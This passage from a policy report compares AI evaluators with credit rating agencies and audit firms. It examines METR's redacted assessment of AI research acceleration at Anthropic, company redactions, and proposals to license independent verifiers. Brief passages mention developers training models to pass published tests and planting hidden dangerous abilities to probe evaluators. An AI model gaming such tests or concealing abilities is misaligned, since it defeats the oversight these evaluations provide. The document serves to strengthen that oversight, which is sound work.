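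The more serious problem is that people outside the Commission may never learn of an alert. The Commission cannot rewrite an alert, and it may have good reasons for rejecting one. But when the AI Office closes an alert that nobody else has seen, MEPs cannot question the decision, and outsiders cannot tell that the panel found anything.

The Commission could fix much of this by amending its own implementing regulation. The amendment would require the panel to send each alert to Parliament at the same time as the AI Office, in confidence if necessary, and to publish a summary within a fixed period. The AI Office would have to publish its reasons for closing an alert, and pay for work on alerts at the same rate as other work. Under the present rules, the panel cannot issue an alert if only 30 of its 60 experts think a model is dangerous. The amendment would let members who lost the vote on an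 alert attach a minority opinion, as EFSA's scientists can.

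## Credit rating agencies and audit firms

Credit rating agencies and company auditors are paid by the clients they judge. A bank or company that wants to sell bonds hires an agency such as Moody's, S&P or Fitch to assess how likely it is to repay. A listed company hires an accounting firm to assess whether its accounts are reliable. Investors depend on these assessments, but the client decides whom to hire next time. Private AI evaluators that work under contracts with developers have the same conflict of interest. Governments have tried to hold both industries accountable for their work, while barring regulators from interfering with the content of credit ratings.

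### The AAA mortgage securities

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. In the 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead, and they were still doing so when banks started bundling huge numbers of home loans into securities. The best grade, AAA, is supposed to mean that a default is extremely unlikely. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

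The downgrades alone do not show that agencies inflated ratings to please banks. Moody's models gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, and many people who were not paid by banks made the same mistake. But a bank that disliked a provisional rating could take its business to a rival agency. Posner's *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* reports that the US government sued S&P for $5 billion in 2013, accusing it of catering to bankers who wanted high ratings while calling its process independent. A judge let the case go ahead that July (JURIST, *Federal judge denies credit rating agency’s motion to dismiss fraud lawsuit*, 2013). S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion without admitting that it had broken the law.

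S&P had claimed that the lawsuit was retaliation for lowering the US government's own rating from AAA to AA+ in August 2011. The downgrade infuriated the Treasury, and the lawsuit followed eighteen months later. S&P formally withdrew the claim when it settled, so no court ruled on it. Moody's, which had kept the government's rating at AAA, paid about $864 million in 2017 over similar accusations, which makes retaliation a less convincing explanation. Still, any evaluator that can be sued for fraud has to consider whether its findings have angered someone who could sue.

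### What regulators may not touch

In 2006, before the financial crisis, Congress barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and state and local governments from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them (Securities Exchange Act, section 15E(c)(2); 15 U.S.C. § 78o–7).

Congress kept the ban after the crash, and its 2010 amendments made the ban override the rest of section 15E. But the amendments also stated that the ban is no defence when the SEC sues for fraud, and they required rating agencies to have effective internal controls.

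The EU adopted its own rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009). Article 23, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, says that public authorities "shall not interfere with the content of credit ratings or methodologies". The ban applies to the European Commission, the member states' authorities and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies. Britain kept the clause after leaving the EU and applied it to the Treasury, whose debts the agencies rate.

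The clauses are narrower than they sound. Article 23 applies to authorities "carrying out their duties under this Regulation", so it does not cover a finance minister who calls an agency to complain. The American clause protects only agencies registered with the SEC and does not mention other federal departments. Neither clause restrains the client, who has the most to gain from a better rating.

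Regulators still have plenty to do.

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The SEC must refuse an agency that lacks the money or managers to produce ratings with integrity | Agencies must register with ESMA |
| Methods | The agency's board approves them, and the agency discloses them and applies changes consistently | Methods must be rigorous, systematic, continuous and tested against past results |
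| Examination | The SEC examines every registered agency each year and publishes a summary | ESMA can ask an agency at any time to show that it complies |
| Performance | Agencies publish their original ratings and later changes in a comparable form | Agencies supply their rating histories to a public database |
| Conflicts of interest | Sales considerations may not influence ratings | Agencies must manage conflicts and disclose them |
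| Penalties | Fines, suspension or loss of registration | Fines under a fixed formula, up to 20% of a year's turnover |

American law also requires a rating agency to act when an analyst leaves for a company whose securities they helped to rate in the previous year. The agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. The same rule would suit an AI evaluator whose staff join developers.

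The SEC can also suspend an agency's registration for one class of securities, such as mortgage bonds, if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity. In deciding, it must consider whether the agency's ratings of that class have been inaccurate for a sustained period. This holds agencies accountable for outcomes, but one unwelcome rating is not enough to trigger a suspension.

### A fine for a skipped step

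ESMA's case against Scope Ratings, a German agency, shows how a regulator can punish careless work without judging the rating. Scope rated covered bonds, which are backed by both the issuing bank and a pool of loans that the bank sets aside. In 2015 Scope published a method in which it promised to analyse this pool thoroughly for every covered bond it rated. It then issued 622 ratings but left this analysis out of 559 of them, according to ESMA's *Public Notice* (2020).

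Scope reasonably argued that it had told investors about the missing step in its press releases, and that the step could not have changed any of the 559 ratings. They were already AAA because of the banks' strength and the laws protecting bondholders, and under Scope's method the pool could raise a rating but never lower it. ESMA still fined Scope €550,000, plus €90,000 for changing the method in 2016 without consulting the public or properly notifying ESMA.

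Scope appealed. In *Scope Ratings GmbH against The European Securities and Markets Authority* (2020), the Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities cited Article 23 and agreed that designing a method is up to the agency. Scope was free to write a method without the extra step, as it did in 2016, but it had to follow the 2015 method while that was in force. The Board held that the breach ended when the new method came in, even though the old ratings stayed the same. ESMA had punished Scope for not following the method it had told readers it would use, and had taken no view on whether the bonds deserved AAA. In The Covered Bond Report's *ESMA fines Scope €640k for covered bond rating failings*, Scope says that nobody had queried its ratings.

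The way ESMA calculates fines also protects findings. The regulation sets a basic amount, which depends partly on the agency's size, and a list of multipliers, such as 1.5 for a breach lasting more than six months. ESMA therefore cannot raise an agency's fine for downgrading an EU government.

ESMA has more discretion over exceptions, because an agency may depart from its method for an "objective reason" and ESMA decides which reasons count. It was right to reject an exception that covered 90% of the ratings. But a published method sometimes handles a case badly, and a regulator could be more forgiving of departures that lead to ratings it welcomes. ESMA should therefore publish its decisions on exceptions so that others can compare them.

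An AI evaluator that registers its test plan could likewise face a penalty for omitting a test without explanation, whatever the other tests found. It would need more room for exceptions than Scope did, because a planned test can turn out to be useless on an unfamiliar model.

ESMA later fined Scope €2,197,500, more than three times as much, for failings over conflicts of interest. In one of these failings, Scope did not disclose in a rating report that it had provided other services, according to FX News Group's *ESMA imposes €2.2M fine on Scope Ratings*.

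### Inspecting an audit

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, which inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

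The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 of Deloitte's audits. Inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random, and four for a team that studies current problems. They read only parts of each audit, usually the difficult ones. The share of audits they find faulty is therefore a poor measure of the firm's work as a whole.

For each audit, the inspectors ask whether the firm had enough suitable evidence for its opinion when it signed. In three of the 64, they decided that Deloitte did not. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that parts of the company used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. The company's accounts may still have been correct, but inspectors often cannot tell because they have the auditor's files and not the company's books.

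This kind of process accountability would transfer well to AI testing. An inspector could check from an evaluator's file on a model whether the tests supported the conclusion at the time, without access to the model or a view on how dangerous it is. The inspector would need to examine both reassuring and alarming findings, and to choose some of them at random.

The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits but identifies the audited companies only by letters. It withholds criticisms of the audit firm's general quality controls for a year, and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. This gives the firm a reason to fix problems quickly, though investors may never learn about them. AI evaluators could be more open with inspectors about their weaknesses if they were given a similar delay, but it should not cover errors in findings people already rely on.

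### A sudden improvement

Inspectors have recently found far fewer faults at the Big Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which inspectors thought the evidence did not support the auditor's opinion. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

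| Inspection year | Big Four audits with unsupported opinions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. It was much higher at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024.

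George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so quickly. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate had been 37% two years before. He also notes that the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last.

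An audit firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to send objections to the PCAOB's board, which can change the draft. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the result before publication. Kramer suspects that the board or, less likely, the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The board's new chairman spent forty years at EY, and the SEC's chief accountant is a former EY partner. Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about EY. He admits that his explanation is speculative, and the drafts are secret by law.

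Some evidence points the other way. The PCAOB's acting chair was already reporting better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chairman arrived. The 8% rate is also less surprising given that the rate was 12% in 2020. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025, so they were not lenient with everybody, though this does not rule out special treatment for the largest firms. The PCAOB also warns that results from different years may not be comparable, because it changes which audits and topics it looks at.

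Outsiders can't settle the matter without comparing the drafts with the published reports. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the drafts, which the firms may share with them, or that Congress demand the drafts. A law for inspectors of AI evaluators could avoid the problem by requiring that the inspectors' own conclusions appear alongside any changes their board makes.

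### The fight over the PCAOB

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July. The board completed 28 enforcement cases about audits that year before she left and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

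The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, including a 52% cut in the chair's pay. It said it was protecting businesses from excessive burdens. A week later the SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, along with three other new members. Only one previous member stayed. The SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will since the Supreme Court removed their double protection against dismissal in 2010, and it has replaced them under presidents of both parties.

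Logothetis began reviewing the PCAOB's inspection programme in the spring, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The PCAOB then proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. A bill to reorganise the SEC passed a House committee by 28 votes to 23 (House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Services Advances 10 Bills and a Resolution*). The committee's chairman said the bill would strengthen audit oversight.

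The SEC is also setting up its own group to pursue bad audits. The group will look for basic failures, such as an audit that no second reviewer checked, and the SEC's chief enforcement accountant does not expect it to second-guess auditors' judgments, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (2026). The PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units in November 2026 and was still operating in December (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

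An elected government may decide that audit regulation costs too much. But the findings of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, have little protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and board and can review its reports before they are published. Anyone designing an inspectorate for AI evaluators has to protect the inspectors' findings as well as the evaluators'.

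### Who pays and who chooses

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974. In a 2012 article, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie used this difference in timing as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that payment by issuers affected ratings, though it does not show which agency's ratings had been more accurate.

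An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is more persuasive because the researchers could check the auditors' measurements. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published findings in 2013 showing that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

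For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions. Still, combining a central fund, random assignment and repeat tests would be sensible for evaluators whom developers now choose and pay, including the private verifiers that some legislators want to license.

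American law required a study of assigning agencies to rate mortgage securities and similar products (U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*). The SEC carried out the study but never introduced such a system. One good argument against it is that an agency that receives work regardless of its record has less reason to do it well. Another is that whoever assigns the work can withhold it from evaluators whose findings they dislike. A lottery among qualified evaluators would limit that power, as long as the qualifications did not depend on past findings.

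There is little good evidence that the 2010 reforms improved ratings. In a 2015 article, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The law had made agencies easier to sue, and they seem to have protected themselves by being more pessimistic. An AI evaluator that faced heavy penalties only for missed dangers would have the same incentive. The study covers only corporate bonds, so it does not show whether ratings improved for mortgage securities, where they had failed much more badly.

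The evidence for inspecting audits is more encouraging. Some countries would not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory; China refused until 2022. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might fail, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the lower rate of apparent manipulation suggests that the auditors had become more careful and not just more pessimistic.

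### When the method itself is bad

A regulator with no power over rating methods may have to let an agency use a bad one. If the SEC had noticed in 2007 that the agencies' mortgage models underestimated a fall in house prices, section 15E(c)(2) would have stopped it from ordering a better model. Similarly, a developer could choose a private evaluator whose tests rarely find problems, and a law protecting the evaluator's methods would protect those tests too.

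Supporters of the ban can reply that a regulator's model might be no better, and that if every agency had to use it, they would all make the same mistakes. A regulator can instead make agencies disclose their methods and results so that others can find the weaknesses. The SEC's case against Morningstar's rating agency shows that it can enforce this. The agency had published a description of how it rated securities backed by commercial property loans. The SEC alleged that the description didn't disclose that analysts could adjust the model's stress tests, and that they "overwhelmingly" adjusted them in the direction that produced better ratings for clients.

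Morningstar accused the SEC of trying to regulate the substance of its methods, according to the finance magazine CFO. *SEC's suit over Morningstar CMBS ratings clears first hurdle* (Sherry, 2022) reports that the judge let the SEC pursue its claims that Morningstar had not disclosed enough for readers to understand the process and had poor internal controls. Morningstar then agreed to pay $1.15 million (SEC, *Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC*, 2022). The SEC did not have to prove that any rating was wrong, and it did not tell Morningstar to stop making adjustments. Investors could have judged the adjustments for themselves if they had known about them.

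A rating agency can be liable for fraud if it issues a rating it does not believe. In one case, Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the argument that ratings are merely subjective, calling them "fact-based opinions" (SDNY Blog's *Judge Scheindlin Allows Fraud Claims Against Ratings Agencies to Proceed*). An agency that issues a rating tells investors that it has analysed the data and reached a conclusion. An AI evaluator that published a verdict without doing the tests would similarly be making a false statement about its work.

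Checking a method against past results works less well for rare disasters. A mortgage model checked only against years of rising house prices would have passed. AI evaluators have even less history, so reviewers need to try a method on deliberately difficult cases, such as a model in which someone has hidden a known dangerous ability. If the method misses the ability, the reviewers can publish that result without telling the evaluator what to conclude about any other model.

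Disclosure also helps people who want to cheat. Before 2008, banks could use the agencies' published models to assemble the cheapest pool of loans that would still earn a AAA rating. Developers could likewise train an AI model to pass a published test. An AI evaluator should therefore publish what it measures, how it scores answers, and how often its method misses dangers planted to test it. It should show the test questions only to reviewers who have no stake in the result.

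## Private AI auditors and verifiers

An AI evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, whereas S&P could downgrade the US government using public figures. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies. Those companies largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public can read.

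In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. Both had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has since given six employees of METR, the non-profit that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

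Anthropic plans three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the text |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third, which includes METR | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

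SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means SecureBio is writing about a company that will soon decide whether to expand SecureBio's role.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets outside evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator is allowed to say when the company withholds something.

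### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The project ran under separate terms and began before Anthropic created its tiers.

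Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked on their assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, records of how much code was written by staff and by AI agents, and forecasts for future models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

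METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that share is simply subtracted from the extra speed, Anthropic's rate of improvement without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the following twelve months. But it was not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them had changed several times as it received more information.

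The public can check only part of this. METR's main published measure is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could conclude that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had barely increased.

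The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, but METR had warned against relying on such evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and cited earlier research on how badly people estimate how much AI helps them. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore depends heavily on material it could not publish.

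### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

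Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

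This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have. A rival that learnt which stage of training had benefited most from AI would know where to put its own effort. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the text it would have removed for safety alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It is unclear which answer would have suited the company. Investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

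Anthropic left the main conclusions in place, including some that were awkward for the company. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

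METR could say so because it had also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was true but would have left readers with the wrong impression. An evaluator without access to the private report could not have discovered this, and one that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might not have been able to report it.

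### How readers could tell that evidence was missing

METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It put a notice at the top of the assessment and, further down, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

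The table lets readers ask about material they cannot see, as does the Pentagon's public list of its reports to Congress. Readers must still trust METR that the table is complete, and METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

A redaction table also does not cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company may have good reasons to narrow a project that is running late or involves trade secrets. But Anthropic, unlike METR, already knew how it used its computing power and could predict what the check would find. Cancelling a test at that point can prevent an unwelcome finding without any redaction, so evaluators should always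 disclose the cancellation, as METR did here.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material was important. These are good criteria, but METR is not the ideal body to apply them. It admitted in its spring report on four developers that it contested relatively few redactions, and it acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies.

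Somebody who does not need Anthropic's goodwill could read the full 100 pages instead. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Less drastically, an inspector sworn to secrecy could compare the full and public versions and say whether the public one was fair. Neither Congress nor the inspector could alter METR's conclusions under these arrangements.

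Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish enough to make such an inspector less necessary. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. Publishing it lets competitors copy safety methods that work and lets outside scientists join the debate about standards. If evaluators only have to announce a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one without anyone noticing, but published evidence makes poor reasoning harder to hide. METR acknowledged that its own November assessment fell short of this standard.

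### Working without a fee

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. For the assessment at Anthropic, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

Free tokens can make an evaluator dependent on the provider, even if they seem trivial beside an auditor's fee. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as controlled by the evaluator, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they treat a provider's credits as only partly controlled. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources those tests relied on never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers counted freedom from the provider's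 approval as an element of independence. It still describes METR's position fairly well, since METR would survive if Anthropic stopped providing tokens but could not repeat this assessment without Anthropic's data.

Job offers can create a conflict of interest, as payments can. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which would go further. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. The ban on shares is easy to enforce, but operational independence is much harder to ensure, since an evaluator that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its data depends on the company in practice while the work lasts.

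Unlike METR, some evaluators charge developers for their work. Kalkar and colleagues cite the consulting firm Accenture's work with Anthropic to build an evaluation practice as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. A paid evaluator has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does, because it could lose income as well as access.

### Licensing the verifiers

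Several legislators want to replace these private agreements with a licensing system. The government would approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether AI developers meet set safety standards. The idea has supporters in both parties. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Americans viewed it positively, but the survey came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, and few respondents can have known much about IVOs beforehand.

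Under the draft Great American AI Act, IVOs would assess frontier models for catastrophic risks, and CAISI would issue most of their licences. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. The IVO would verify that the developer was controlling catastrophic risks.

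Both proposals would give the Commerce Department influence over private evaluators that it does not have now. If the White House disliked METR's November report, it could complain, but it could not put METR out of business. If developers had to use licensed evaluators, an evaluator that lost its licence would lose most of its work. CAISI's head can be dismissed within days, so an IVO might reasonably worry about who would decide on its renewal. The licensing body would need to act only on listed grounds, such as falsified tests, undisclosed payments or repeated departures from the evaluator's own method. The evaluator would also need a hearing and a court appeal before the licence ended.

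The states have moved faster than Congress.

| State and law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 797 (April 2026) | Lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 (May 2026) | Starts a pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards |
| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
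| California, SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require anyone to use one |
| California, AB 1405 (companion to SB 813) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |

Ohio also has a bill that would create a voluntary licence. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, which creates a market, but it does not designate which auditors count as independent. California designates independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Designation alone could even weaken scrutiny if companies choose the most agreeable evaluator on the list and then advertise that a state-approved body reviewed them.

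In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework in which the government assigns audits. This would remove developers' reason to look for a lenient evaluator and evaluators' reason to court developers. The official who assigned the audits could still send a sensitive one to a lenient auditor, so random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be safer.

### Who would check the auditors

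Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects audit firms. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need the government's final approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They chose this model to combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests copying it with care, because the SEC can replace its board at will and review its reports before publication.

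They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit can establish. At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second involves more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Labeling audits this way would help readers judge a report like METR's, since METR had unusually deep access but could not independently confirm everything it was told. Under their proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse automatically when the facts they relied on changed.

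AEF-1 is a standard for checking whether an evaluator had what it needed for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, the evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally have access to its internal workings. It should also have enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The November assessment does well on time and access to data, but less well on control, since Anthropic dropped one part of the scope and removed much of the evidence from the presentation. AEF-1 is useful because someone can apply it without an opinion on how dangerous the model is, and would reach the same answer whether or not the findings were alarming.

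Kalkar and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues about what an evaluator should examine. They want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system, used for a particular purpose by particular people. The same model might need independent checks when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails. They think current proposals focus too much on frontier companies and catastrophic risks, and too little on ordinary uses that already harm people. Kalkar and all three colleagues are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the market they describe.

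Narrow findings are easier to defend and harder for a company to misuse in its advertising. But METR's assessment covered a whole company, including models that no customer had used. If evaluators had examined only defined services, nobody would have been responsible for assessing how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. A licensing law could provide for both, with a few audits of the companies that build the most capable models and a larger number of checks on risky uses. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, not IVOs, decide which risks deserve attention, which would keep the evaluators out of a political decision.

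### When the evidence is insufficient

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an IVO be able to report insufficient evidence as a valid finding. This would let the evaluator describe the situation accurately when a developer withholds something important. Otherwise, it would have to either fail the model, claiming a danger it has not found, or pass it, rewarding the developer for withholding information.

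In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR relied partly on its own tests and on what had happened since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other faults, the report's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published its review of the original report alongside a later one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see both the faults and what outside scrutiny had changed, which they could not have learned from a pass verdict alone.

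If a developer could release a model after the third answer, insufficient evidence, it would be better off withholding an alarming document. If that answer blocked release, an evaluator could avoid mistakes by always giving it. One solution is to make the evaluator name the evidence it lacks and give the developer a fixed time to supply it, with release on hold until then. The overseer could then check from the file whether the request was reasonable, and track how often each evaluator gave this answer and whether it was later able to decide.

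### Powers that can direct a finding

Five powers over private evaluators may let someone change a finding before release or punish the evaluator for it, so these powers can fail the test for direction.

| Power | How it could direct a finding | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the text | The client refuses to approve an unwelcome conclusion | The client corrects facts and proposes redactions, but cannot stop publication |
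| Redaction | The client removes the conclusion, or the evidence that makes it convincing | Listed grounds, a notice to readers and an outside inspector who sees the full text |
| Choice of auditor | The client avoids evaluators with a record of harsh findings | Random assignment among qualified evaluators |
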